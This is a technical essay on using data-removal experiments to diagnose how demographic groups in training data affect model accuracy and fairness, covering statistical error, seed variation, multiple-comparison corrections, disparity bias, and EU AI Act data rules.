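The average MAGIC score of the worked examples was close to zero. About as many of them appeared among the most harmful 5 percent of blocks as among the most helpful 5 percent. Adding up the scores would therefore have suggested that the worked examples hardly mattered, yet without them the model solved nothing. The scores covered only 100 updates and the deletion lasted much longer, so this isn't a direct test of the formula, but the failure resembles the one in the salary example. (The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, which may explain part of the collapse.)

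Ranking the four types by how often they appeared among the extreme scores was a better guide, and it gave the same order as the actual losses. A random ranking of four types would match that order 1 time in 24, so the agreement is encouraging but could be luck.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Another way to save computation is to remove each group from the training data and train a much smaller model on the rest. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) examined whether changing the training data affects small and large language models similarly. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets, such as Wikipedia alone or text an algorithm had selected for a particular task, and compared the models' losses on six test sets.

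Models with 57 million parameters generally ranked the datasets much as models with 760 million did, but took 1/175 as much computation to train. At that ratio, a removal experiment on 100 languages would take less than 60 percent of the computation of one large training run. Small models could be informative even on tests where they answered no better than chance, because the loss also reflects the probability a model gives to the right answer. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were unreliable on two of the six test sets, both of which involved question answering.

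In a related test on images, Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK scores from small classifiers to predict how a large one would respond to deletions from its training data. The predictions correlated only weakly with the results of retraining, but the correlation fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the small classifier was 1,000 times smaller.

The language-model result is more promising for removal experiments, though it concerns much larger changes. Swapping Wikipedia for another source replaces all the training data, while removing one language from a hundred may only slightly change the loss on another. Small models could rank whole datasets correctly and still get such small differences wrong. They may even get the sign wrong, since Longpre and colleagues found that languages interfere with each other much more in small models than in large ones. A language that appears harmful in a 57-million-parameter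 model could be harmless or useful in the model people will use. A developer could check for this by repeating a few of the removals at two or three model sizes to see whether the contributions shrink or change sign as the model grows.

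## How large an effect must be before it can be trusted

Both scores used to calculate a contribution could change with different test photographs or another seed. For the face models, own contributions range from 3.4 to 12.7 points, while most cross-group contributions are between 0.4 and 1.3. An error of half a point would hardly matter for an own contribution but could create or erase a cross-group one.

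### Error from the test set

If a model answers a share p of n independent test examples correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar examples. With 6,000 pairs of faces and 93 percent accuracy, it is 0.33 percentage points. A range of ±1.96 standard errors, here ±0.65 points, contains the true score about 95 percent of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beneath every score, along with the number of test questions. Neither Huber and colleagues nor Kolla and Savadamuthu print standard errors or intervals with their accuracies.

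A contribution is calculated from two scores, so it contains the errors of both. If these errors are independent, their variances add, which gives a standard error of about 0.47 points and a 95 percent margin of about 0.9. In the two face matrices, the smallest contribution of a group to its own score is 3.43, with a margin of 0.86, so it would still be clearly positive if the true margin were three times as large. Of the 24 cross-group contributions, 11 exceed their margins. The only negative one, −0.28, is well within its margin.

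The errors are not really independent, because both models take the same test. A pair of blurred photographs is hard for both, and its effect on the difference largely cancels. Miller's formula for the paired standard error subtracts this common part:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. If the two errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

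For right-or-wrong answers, the calculation depends only on the pairs where the models disagree. Suppose the baseline alone is right on 165 pairs and the reduced model alone is right on 135. The contribution is 30 pairs out of 6,000, or 0.5 points, and its standard error is about √300 / 6,000, or 0.29 points. Pairing cuts the margin of error from 0.93 to 0.57 points, but the contribution is still within it. If the models disagreed on only 170 pairs, split 100 to 70, the contribution would still be 0.5 points, but it would be significant because the margin would be 0.43. A researcher can't distinguish these cases from the accuracies alone, and so has to keep the answers to individual pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparisons as a general rule, since they add precision without more training or testing.

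Test examples can also depend on each other. If one photograph appears in ten pairs, the ten results contain less information than results from ten unrelated pairs. Miller describes a reading test with several questions on each passage, where accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. In *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) simulated two equally good face-matching algorithms. They used five images of each of 50 people and compared every possible pair of images. Three of the six methods they tried for computing confidence intervals could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that one algorithm was worse.

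They recommend Wilson intervals with a correction for this dependence. Wilson intervals also work when errors are rare. If a model makes no mistakes on 50 independent examples, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. The Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0 to 7.1 percent.

### Variation between training runs

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the test photographs into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so those models were hardly better at the task and had happened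 to get more of the first half's photographs right.

Changing the seed changes a model's answers to different test images almost independently. One photograph was classified correctly in 36.2 percent of runs and another in 60.7 percent. If the two results were independent, a model would get both right in 21.97 percent of runs, and models actually did so in 21.83 percent. When answers vary this way, the test-set margin for a single run already covers the variation between seeds, because it is calculated as if every answer were a matter of chance. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) confirms the pattern for much faster training. Over 10,000 runs per setting, the variance in true accuracy was at least five times smaller than the variance in test-set accuracy.

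Jordan found exceptions when training was unstable or unfinished, and when the test data differed from the training data. Removing a group from the training data creates such a difference for that group. The random seed can then make a model better or worse on the whole group at once, and a larger test set doesn't reduce that variation.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with six random seeds, using 460 hours of clear recordings. The share of words it got wrong varied between seeds by only 0.04 points on similar recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. In another test set, Black speakers had the highest error rate of any group. Their error rate spanned 4.68 points across the six runs, while the usual 95 percent interval from a single run was 1.76 points wide.

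When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the test-set interval for the error ratio became nine times narrower, but the ratio's standard deviation between seeds hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. Training on 960 hours of more varied data made the seed matter less for most groupings. Their model started from pretrained weights and trained for one pass, so the numbers may not apply to face models trained from scratch. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also reports that training variance was about twice the test-set variance when adapting a language model. It treats repeated seeds as a control condition, since they show how much scores vary when only the seed changes.

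Results for small groups tend to vary most. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Across 50 runs, the overall score changed little, but the gap in error rates between women and men varied widely. High-earning women were the rarest combination of sex and income in the training data, and predictions for them were almost twice as likely to change late in training as those for any other combination.

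The order of the training examples caused nearly all of this variation. Runs with the same order but different starting weights had almost the same gaps at each stage of training (a correlation of 0.94), while runs with the same starting weights but different orders did not (0.04). A removal experiment can't keep the order fixed, because deleting a group changes which examples appear together in a batch. Using the same seed for the baseline and the reduced model therefore does little to reduce this variation.

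Ganesh and colleagues propose a substitute for repeated training that takes less computation. They scored one run after each of its last 200 passes through the data and found about the same distribution of gaps as in 200 separate runs. This may not work for the face models. Both teams reduced the learning rate sharply towards the end of training, so successive versions of one model probably differ much less than separate runs do.

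Changing the random seed measures only how much results vary for one fixed dataset. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) also varied the training sample. For each task, they drew 101 new training sets at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and trained a model on each. One task used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. The false alarm rate averaged 14.7 percent for non-white defendants and 12.6 percent for white ones. The average gap of 2.1 points had a standard deviation of 1.8, so a single model could easily show no gap or one twice as large. After accounting for this variation, they found that error rates were close to equal across groups on most of the benchmarks they tested, though one income dataset still had a clear gap between the sexes.

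The kind of repetition a removal experiment needs depends on the claim. Repeating it with new random seeds is enough for a claim about BUPT-Balancedface itself. A claim about African faces in general also depends on which 7,000 African people the dataset includes, so it requires resampling those people or collecting images of others.

### How many runs

Let s be the standard deviation of a group's score between seeds, and suppose the experimenter trains r models with the group and r without it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/r). To detect a true effect d in 80 percent of experiments, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, d must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for r gives

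$$r \approx \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times s^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}.$$

This assumes that the experimenter already knows s. Usually the experimenter must estimate s from the same few runs, and the t-test, which accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate, requires a larger effect.

| Runs per condition | Smallest detectable effect if s is known | Smallest detectable effect with a t-test |
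|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 s | 3.1 s |
| 5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s |
| 10 | 1.3 s | 1.3 s |
| 20 | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |

Moussi and colleagues report only the average of the three runs for each condition. If recall varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, the smallest difference that three runs per condition could reliably detect would be 0.023 at best, or 0.031 with a t-test. The clearest result in the ethnicity experiment would be near that limit: the model trained without Black faces had recall on Black faces 0.022 to 0.030 lower than the other two reduced models. The differences for the other groups, about 0.01, would be far below it.

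Three runs per condition are too few for a rank test such as the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores, to reach the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two sets of three, so even if every baseline run beats every reduced run, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per condition, the lowest possible p-value is 0.03.

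Five runs can also miss a large effect. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compares a new training method with four others. In a noisy setting, a test with five seeds found no significant difference, but one with fifteen found a significant difference between the new method and every competitor. The five-seed test had low statistical power. In simulations based on the original five seeds, the test detected competitors' results that were 1.5 times as bad 33 percent of the time with five seeds, 69 percent with ten and 84 percent with fifteen.

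*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to run a pilot with about ten seeds, measure the spread, decide on the smallest effect that would matter, and then calculate the number of runs. A ten-seed pilot gives only a rough answer. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true spread could be 1.8 times the estimate, which would require more than three times as many runs. Ginjala and colleagues used six seeds and regard their calculations as accurate only to an order of magnitude. For one accent comparison, the formula gave 94 seeds, which they interpret as more than anyone will train. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that the calculated error rates can be wrong if the data doesn't meet the tests' assumptions.

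Extra baseline runs are a good use of a limited budget because every entry in the removal matrix depends on the baseline. If the baseline happens to score 0.3 points too low on Asian faces, every estimated contribution to Asian faces will also be 0.3 points too low. With four groups and three runs per condition, three more baseline runs reduce the seed error of all sixteen entries by 13 percent, while three more runs of one reduced model would improve only the four entries in its row.

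### Sixteen chances of a false alarm

A test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm in one of every twenty cases where there is no real effect. A removal matrix for four groups has 16 entries. If no group's data had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.95^{16} = 0.56.$$

For 22 languages, the matrix would have 484 entries and about 24 false alarms on average.

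The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 16 entries, each needs a p-value below 0.0031, or a contribution of at least 2.96 standard errors instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent even when the tests depend on each other. They do here, because the entries in a column share a baseline. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

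Ginjala and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank/16, and accepts that result and all those before it. This guarantees an expected share of at most 5 percent if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

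The next table shows the results of applying these rules to all 16 entries in each face matrix. It counts only the 12 cross-group contributions, because every own contribution passes every test. The p-values use unpaired standard errors, because paired ones can't be computed from the published scores.

| Correction | Significant cross-group contributions, Huber and colleagues | Significant cross-group contributions, Kolla and Savadamuthu |
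|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0 | 6 |
| Holm or Bonferroni | 0 | 2 |

The two entries that pass the strictest test are the contribution of Caucasian data to African faces (1.28 points) and the contribution of African data to Indian faces (1.25). In the other matrix, these entries are 0.99 and 0.87. Both contributions are probably positive, but this is weak evidence that either group's data is special, because removing a group's data without replacing it shrinks the training set, which would cause some loss by itself.

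Looking for the most helpful group can also mislead, because a group may rank highest by chance. Suppose three groups contribute equally to a fourth, and the score of each reduced model has an error of 0.33 points. The highest of the three measured contributions will still be about 0.28 points above their average. Choosing the comparisons before training avoids this problem and leaves fewer tests to correct for. Ginjala and colleagues fixed their main grouping and measure in advance and treated everything else as secondary. In a removal experiment with four groups, a natural choice would be each group's contribution to its own score.

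### Why disparity comes out too high

Random errors can raise or lower each group's score, but they usually increase the measured disparity between groups. If a model serves all groups equally, the true disparity is zero, but random errors make the measured scores differ. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that this affects all the common measures of disparity, including the gap and the ratio between the best and worst groups.

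With K groups and a standard error $\sigma_g$ for each group's score, the expected square of the measured disparity is

$$\text{true disparity}^2 + \frac{K-1}{K} \times \text{average of } \sigma_g^2.$$

If a face detector had a true recall of 0.88 on each of four groups, with 300 test faces per group, each group's score would have a variance of 0.88 × 0.12 / 300 = 0.00035. Three quarters of that is 0.00026, and its square root is 0.016, so the detector would typically show a disparity of about 0.016 even with no real difference between the groups. The ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate would be around 1.4 instead of 1.

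These numbers are realistic for a dataset like WIDER-FAIR. Its three smaller ethnic groups have about 4,700 images between them, so a test set with a fifth of the data would contain roughly 300 images from each. Lum and colleagues correct for the upward bias by estimating the noise term and subtracting it, and they set the result to zero if it is negative. With 300 test faces per group, the correction would change the disparities that Moussi and colleagues measured as follows:

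| Training data | Measured disparity | Corrected, assuming 300 test faces per group |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Without Black faces | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Without Indian faces | 0.021 | 0.013 |

For the face-recognition models, with 6,000 pairs per group, the correction hardly matters. It lowers the baseline disparity in Huber and colleagues' experiment from 1.05 to about 1.01 points.

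The bias also distorts comparisons between ways of grouping people. Dividing the same test set into 40 language groups instead of 15 age groups leaves fewer people in each group, so the measured disparity rises even if the model treats languages and ages equally well. Lum and colleagues warn that a developer could then reduce accuracy for everyone to fix a disparity that doesn't exist.

A common way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test data and recalculates the disparity each time. Without a correction, this makes the problem worse, because the measured scores already contain random error and resampling adds a second round of it. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people each with no true disparity. The 95 percent bootstrap intervals never contained the true value, even after a correction for one round of error. Correcting for both rounds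 raised coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, to 99.7 percent. When the groups did differ, coverage was 15 percent without a correction, 68 percent with one and 95 percent with both.

They then tested an income classifier on 1994 census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated that its ability to identify high earners differed between racial groups and between age groups. After the double correction, both intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny (the oldest made up 0.1 percent of the test set), so there was too little data to establish a disparity or rule one out.

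A removal experiment tests every model on the same pairs. If the African test pairs happen to be harder than usual, every model does worse on them, which affects every disparity in the experiment. The change in disparity from one model to another is therefore more reliable than either disparity on its own.

The shared test gives only partial protection, since each model still has its own seed and removing a group can change which test examples are difficult. Because disparity is a standard deviation, the same unlucky test pairs can also raise it much more when the groups' true scores are close together than when they are far apart. The shared test gives no protection when comparing groups, because African and Indian faces have different test pairs.

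### What to report

A removal experiment should come with at least the following information:

- The number of runs for the baseline and for each reduced model, with every run's score on every group. Averages alone don't allow readers to calculate the spread. The report should also state whether the runs differed in data order, starting weights, training sample or all of these.
- An interval for each contribution, calculated from paired answers where the models share a test set, and the number of comparisons behind any claim of significance. For disparity, the report should give the corrected value next to the measured one.
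- The number of test examples in each group and the number of different people they come from. A group with 102 test patients and a score of 60 percent has a standard error of nearly 5 points, which a reader can work out only if the paper gives the group's size.
- Results from a random-deletion control, with several different random deletions of the same size. These show how much scores vary when an arbitrary part of the data is missing. If removing a group lowers a score more than each of 19 random deletions does, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The control doesn't rule out confounding, such as a change in the balance of labels, and neither would any number of extra runs.

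## From the results to a diagnosis of the training set

Removing the African photographs from BUPT-Balancedface lowers accuracy on African faces by about 12 points, far more than chance could produce, but the cause isn't clear from the size of the drop alone. African faces may differ from the others in ways a network can learn only from African photographs, which would be a reason to collect more of them. Or the African photographs may be better than the others, which would be a reason to collect better photographs of everyone.

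### Four patterns and their possible causes

| Pattern in the removal matrix | What it suggests | What else could cause it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large own contribution | Other groups' data can't replace the group's own | The group supplied most examples of one label; its training and test data share a source or the same labelling mistakes | Delete random examples with the same mix of labels; test on data from another source |
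| Low score with or without the group's own data | The group's training data is too scarce or too poor to help | Difficult or mislabelled test examples | Relabel a sample of the test set; match test difficulty across groups |
| Other groups improve when the group is removed | The group's data is noisy or conflicts with theirs | A change in label proportions; a misleading pattern common in the group; more useful replacements in a size-matched design; chance | Match the labels; give the group less weight instead of deleting it |
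| All entries near zero | The groups can replace each other | Pretraining on similar data; groups too small to matter; incomplete removal because of wrong group labels; too few runs | Remove two or more groups together; train on each group alone |

Label proportions are easy to overlook because deleting a group also deletes its labels. For example, removing the SONIC images, which are all benign, improved a skin-lesion model.

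### Difficult tests and wrong labels

A group's low score may come from the test. In Kolla and Savadamuthu's experiments, the groups' scores fell in the same order (Caucasian, Indian, African, Asian) whether the models were trained on the balanced BUPT or on MS1MV3, which has few Indian faces. Huber and colleagues found the same order with two ready-made models. If the training mix determined the order, Indian faces would be unlikely to come second both times. Some of the differences probably come from the test pairs, and extra training data would not remove them. This isn't proof, because all these training sets consist largely of celebrity photographs and may share other faults.

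Wrong test labels have two effects. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a share a of yes-or-no questions, and a share e of the test labels is wrong at random. The measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90 percent, and every measured contribution shrinks to 80 percent of its true size. A group with many label errors therefore looks worse served and less dependent on its own data than it is.

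If annotators make the same mistake in a group's training and test data, a model that copies the mistake gets a higher score. Removing the group's training data then lowers the score, although the model may have become more accurate. Experts can check for such mistakes by relabelling a random sample from each group without seeing the original labels.

### Image quality

Kolla and Savadamuthu used software to rate the quality of every face photograph. The next table compares the average ratings with results from their models. The last column is the sum of each group's Shapley values for the other three groups.

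| Group | Quality, training photos | Quality, test photos | Baseline accuracy | Own contribution | Shapley values for other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 71.6 | 70.1 | 94.9 | 11.8 | 32.1 |
| Caucasian | 69.3 | 67.9 | 97.0 | 4.9 | 27.9 |
| Indian | 68.7 | 69.3 | 95.5 | 3.4 | 26.6 |
| Asian | 66.6 | 67.5 | 94.4 | 8.8 | 25.4 |

The groups with better training photographs help the others more, which fits Kolla and Savadamuthu's explanation of why African data is useful. But there are only four groups, and the match depends on using mean quality. By median quality, Indian photographs rank slightly above Caucasian ones. Kolla and Savadamuthu also warn that the rating software may itself be biased.

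Quality doesn't explain how much each group depends on its own data. Asian photographs have the lowest quality rating but contribute the second most to their own group's score. Quality doesn't explain the baseline scores either, since Caucasian faces score highest with test photographs of below-average quality. Kolla and Savadamuthu offer another reason why African photographs contribute so much to their own group's score. In their measurements, African faces are less similar to those of the other groups, while each of the other groups closely resembles at least one other. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by repeating the removals with photographs of equal quality from each group.

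### Traits that travel with the group label

The groups in a dataset can differ in traits that have nothing to do with the label. Kolla and Savadamuthu estimate that women make up only 1.6 percent of the African faces in RFW, compared with 26 to 32 percent in the other groups. The results for African faces are therefore almost entirely results for African men. The high proportion of men may even raise the African score. Hong and colleagues cite Albiero and colleagues (2020), who traced lower accuracy on women to networks that place different women's faces closer together.

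Such a trait can lead a developer to balance the wrong groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better on one sex. Balancing the training data by sex didn't help, and neither did altering the parts of the images that differ between the sexes. Olesen and colleagues (2024) found that men and women had chest drains and ECG wires in different proportions, and that the model used these as signs of disease. When they balanced the test images by drains and wires, the model performed equally well on both sexes.

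Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. In the chest X-ray dataset, the model has to detect fluid around the lungs, and most patients with fluid have a pacemaker, while most without fluid don't. This misleading pattern holds for 95 percent of the images of one sex and 80 percent of the other. The test data don't have this pattern, so a model that relies on pacemakers does badly on them, and its scores for the two sexes can differ.

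They then tried to correct the model with different groupings, either by sampling all groups equally often or by giving more weight to whichever group had the highest loss. The table shows averages over the two methods. The last two columns always compare the same two groups, such as the two sexes, no matter which groups the correction used.

| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy on the worse-served sex or equivalent (%) | Gap (points) |
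|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| Sex or equivalent | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Random groups | 69.3 | 7.5 |
| Pacemaker and disease | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| Pacemaker, disease and sex | 79.2 | 2.0 |

Balancing by sex was no better than balancing random groups. The training data already contained equal numbers of both sexes, with the same rate of disease, so balancing by sex did not change the pacemaker pattern. Balancing by pacemaker and disease gave more weight to the few images that don't fit the pattern, which narrowed the gap between the sexes.

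Dividing this data by sex could make a removal experiment misleading. Across both sexes, 87.5 percent of the images fit the pattern. If we remove the sex in which 95 percent fit, only 80 percent of the remaining images do, so the new model may rely less on pacemakers and do better on the other sex. The matrix would then show that one sex's data harms the other, though the cause is the pacemakers. Dividing the data by pacemaker and disease would be more useful. Patients with a pacemaker but no fluid make up about 6 percent of the images, but removing them should do disproportionate harm because they are one of only two groups that contradict the pattern.

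The broad groups that researchers often use can also hide differences. Alloula and colleagues cite Movva and colleagues (2023), who found that the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four common ethnic groups than between them. In Alloula and colleagues' own experiments, dividing groups more finely did no harm. It is more likely to cause problems in a removal experiment, because each smaller group has fewer test examples and is more likely to be redundant with similar groups.

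Their correction also worked reasonably well when up to 10 percent of the group labels were wrong. Knowing which trait causes the problem is a harder requirement to meet. Alloula and colleagues knew the trait because they built the misleading pattern themselves, and they acknowledge that developers rarely have that knowledge or labels for every relevant trait.

### Adding another hospital's patients

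Hospitals often have too few patients to train a good model, so developers pool their records. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested how pooling affects ethnic groups. They chose 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 patient stays each from eICU, a collection of intensive-care records. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its records and tested it on 400 others. Then they added 1,000 records from another hospital and retrained. The change in score equals the second hospital's contribution in a removal experiment on the pooled data.

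Adding data helped some groups and hurt others. At hospital 458, adding data from any source raised accuracy overall and on White and Black patients, but lowered it on patients recorded as "Other". At hospital 420, accuracy rose overall and on White patients but sometimes fell sharply on the remaining groups, in some cases even when the added records came from hospital 420 itself.

Many of these effects rest on very few patients. Only about 5 percent of hospital 458's patients are in the "Other" group, so a test set of 400 has about 21 of them, and one patient changes the group's score by nearly 5 points. The numbers are even smaller for hospitals 199 and 338, where Tan and colleagues report large gains for Black patients with one type of neural network. Those hospitals have 42 and 41 records of Black patients in total, or about six in a test set of 400. Averaging over five splits of the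 data helps but can't make up for so few patients.

They found a similar pattern in MIMIC-IV, the records of a Boston hospital, where they predicted deaths and treated each type of admission as a separate source. Adding planned admissions to urgent ones raised overall accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered accuracy on Hispanic patients by 1.1 points. The urgent admissions include only 16 Hispanic patients, so the drop amounts to less than one patient.

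Tan and colleagues then tested three simple rules for choosing a source:

- Choose the source with the highest share of patients from the group in question.
- Choose the source with the most patients from that group.
- Choose the source whose patients most resemble the group's patients at the target hospital. To measure this, they trained a classifier to tell the two sets of patients apart. The harder this is, the more similar the patients are.

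With logistic regression, their main model, none of the three measures had a statistically significant relationship with the change in accuracy at the eICU hospitals. A model based on decision trees gave similar results. With the neural network, all three measures predicted gains for Black patients, but for no other group. (The MIMIC-IV tables are no help in judging the first two rules, because they pair each group's share or count with another group's accuracy.)

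### Predicting the right number of cases

Tan and colleagues think the main obstacle is what they call mean discrepancy. For n patients in a group, with true outcomes $y_i$ and predicted outcomes $\hat{y}_i$, each either 0 or 1, it is

$$\text{discrepancy} = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)\right|.$$

If 20 percent of a group's patients die and the model predicts death for 12 percent, the discrepancy is 8 percentage points. The model must be wrong about at least 8 percent of the group, which limits its accuracy to 92 percent. In the eICU experiments, accuracy on the minority groups tended to rise when added data reduced the discrepancy. This helps to explain why a group's share of the training data is, by itself, a poor guide to the model's accuracy on that group. Adding data on Black patients from a hospital with a very different death rate can shift the predictions for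 Black patients elsewhere in the wrong direction.

But part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If FP is the share of patients who are false alarms and FN is the share who are missed cases, the error rate is FP + FN and the discrepancy is |FP − FN|. When an outcome is rare, a model may miss many cases and raise few false alarms, which makes the error rate and the discrepancy almost equal. A low discrepancy doesn't guarantee high accuracy, though. If 10 of 100 patients die, a model that predicts no deaths is 90 percent accurate and has a discrepancy of 10 points, while a model that predicts 10 deaths, all for the wrong patients, is only 80 percent accurate and has no discrepancy.

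The proposed rule is to add the source that reduces the discrepancy most. To apply it, the developer must train a model with each source and test each model on labelled patients from the group. The developer could then compare the models' accuracy instead.

Tan and colleagues also tried calibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities so that, for example, about 30 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent have the outcome. They fitted the adjustment on a separate group of 200 patients. Each cell below gives the average change in accuracy, in points, first without calibration and then with it.

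| Patients | Best added source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.2 / 3.4 | 0.6 / 1.5 | −4.1 / −5.9 |
| Other | 6.1 / 8.7 | 1.2 / 0.1 | −3.4 / −13.0 |
| White | 2.3 / 2.8 | 0.7 / 2.2 | −3.4 / 1.2 |

They conclude that choosing a good source matters more than calibration and that combining the two generally works best. The combination gives the highest figure for White patients and for "Other" patients, but not for Black patients. They also write that calibration improves the worst outcomes, but it does so only for White patients. It makes the worst outcomes worse for the other two groups, by almost 10 points for "Other" patients, probably because most of the 200 patients were White and calibration therefore suited White patients best.

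The gains from the best source are probably too high as well, since the best of a dozen test scores is partly luck.

### Collecting more faces from one group

When an audit finds that face-recognition software works badly for one group, companies often respond by collecting more data from that group. Hong and colleagues at the University of Washington studied this response by adding people from one group at a time to the training data, using three datasets and three types of network.

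On every dataset, the group with the lowest initial score gained significantly more from its own data than from any other group's. The same pattern appears in Kolla and Savadamuthu's two-group models. Whichever single group the training data starts with, adding data from the worst-served group raises accuracy on the worst-served group by 14 to 21 points, while adding data from one of the other groups raises it by less than 9.

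The worst-served group is not necessarily the one missing from the training data. On BUPT, adding an absent group was not always the best way to help it, as the conflicting results for Asian and Indian faces showed. Hong and colleagues reconcile this with their main result by noting that those groups did not have the lowest scores to begin with. So a developer who can collect data from only one group should look at the scores before the group sizes.

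The advantage of a group's own data also shrank as the training set grew. On VMER and the smaller dataset BFW, adding people from the tested group was clearly better when the model had trained on few of them, but the difference narrowed as their number increased. A small pilot could therefore make targeted collection look more valuable than it would be for a large system.

These results look more encouraging than the hospital ones, perhaps because the added faces came from the same collection as the original training faces. The added patients came from other hospitals, so their illnesses, treatment and records could all differ. A removal experiment on existing data is thus better evidence about collecting more from the same source than about buying similar-looking data elsewhere.

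Hong and colleagues warn that collecting data can also violate the privacy of the people in it, and that face recognition may then be used to monitor the same marginalised groups.

### Collect, drop, reweight or relabel

A large own contribution shows that the existing data matters, which is not enough to show that more of it would help. Removing part of the group's data gives a better estimate. If the group's reducible error follows a power law, $\sigma^2 n^{-p}$, then

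$$\text{gain from doubling the data} = \frac{\text{loss from halving it}}{2^p}.$$

The accuracy gained by doubling a group's size is always smaller than the accuracy lost by halving it. When Neto and colleagues halved the number of African people in BUPT, accuracy on African faces fell by 1.5 points. Adding another 7,000 similar people should therefore raise it by less than 1.5 points, even though removing the original 7,000 lowers it by about 12.

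When removing a group's data helps other groups, using the resulting model for everyone usually harms the group whose data was removed, so the diagonal entry matters as much as the negative one. Rolf and colleagues describe an alternative that harms nobody, in which the developer uses the model trained without the data only for the people it helps and keeps the full model for everyone else. The developer could then gain at least the size of the negative entry for the group it helps. This requires knowing each person's group when the model is in use, and the entry has to be a real effect.

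Reweighting a group is an alternative to keeping or dropping it. The baseline gives each of the group's examples a weight of 1, and removal gives them a weight of 0. Those two results aren't enough to find the best weight, which could be 0.3 or more than 1. You can find it by training a few more models at other weights, provided that the groups match the cause of the problem. In the pacemaker example they didn't, so no weighting by sex would have worked.

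A removal matrix gives the weakest support for relabelling. A negative entry or a persistently low score is a reason to inspect a group's labels, but only inspection can show that they are wrong. Jain and colleagues searched for harmful training images and found that many of the worst were mislabelled. Correcting the labels of such images keeps useful information that deleting the images would lose.

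To test the diagnosis, the developer makes the chosen change, retrains the model, and scores every group on examples not used in the diagnosis.

### What European law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets quality criteria for the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems. These systems include software that selects job applicants and some AI in medical devices. Their providers must also establish practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A removal experiment could be one of these practices.

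The experiment needs group labels, and some of the most relevant, such as ethnicity, are sensitive data under European law. A new Article 4a lets providers process such data for this purpose only in exceptional cases, where it is strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

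A provider may find a removal experiment harder to justify than D3M under these conditions, because the experiment needs labels for the whole training set, while D3M needs them only for a small validation set. The ban on sharing could also prevent hospitals from pooling ethnicity records for a joint experiment. Developers of other AI systems, and organisations that use AI, may process sensitive data under the same conditions, but Article 4a doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

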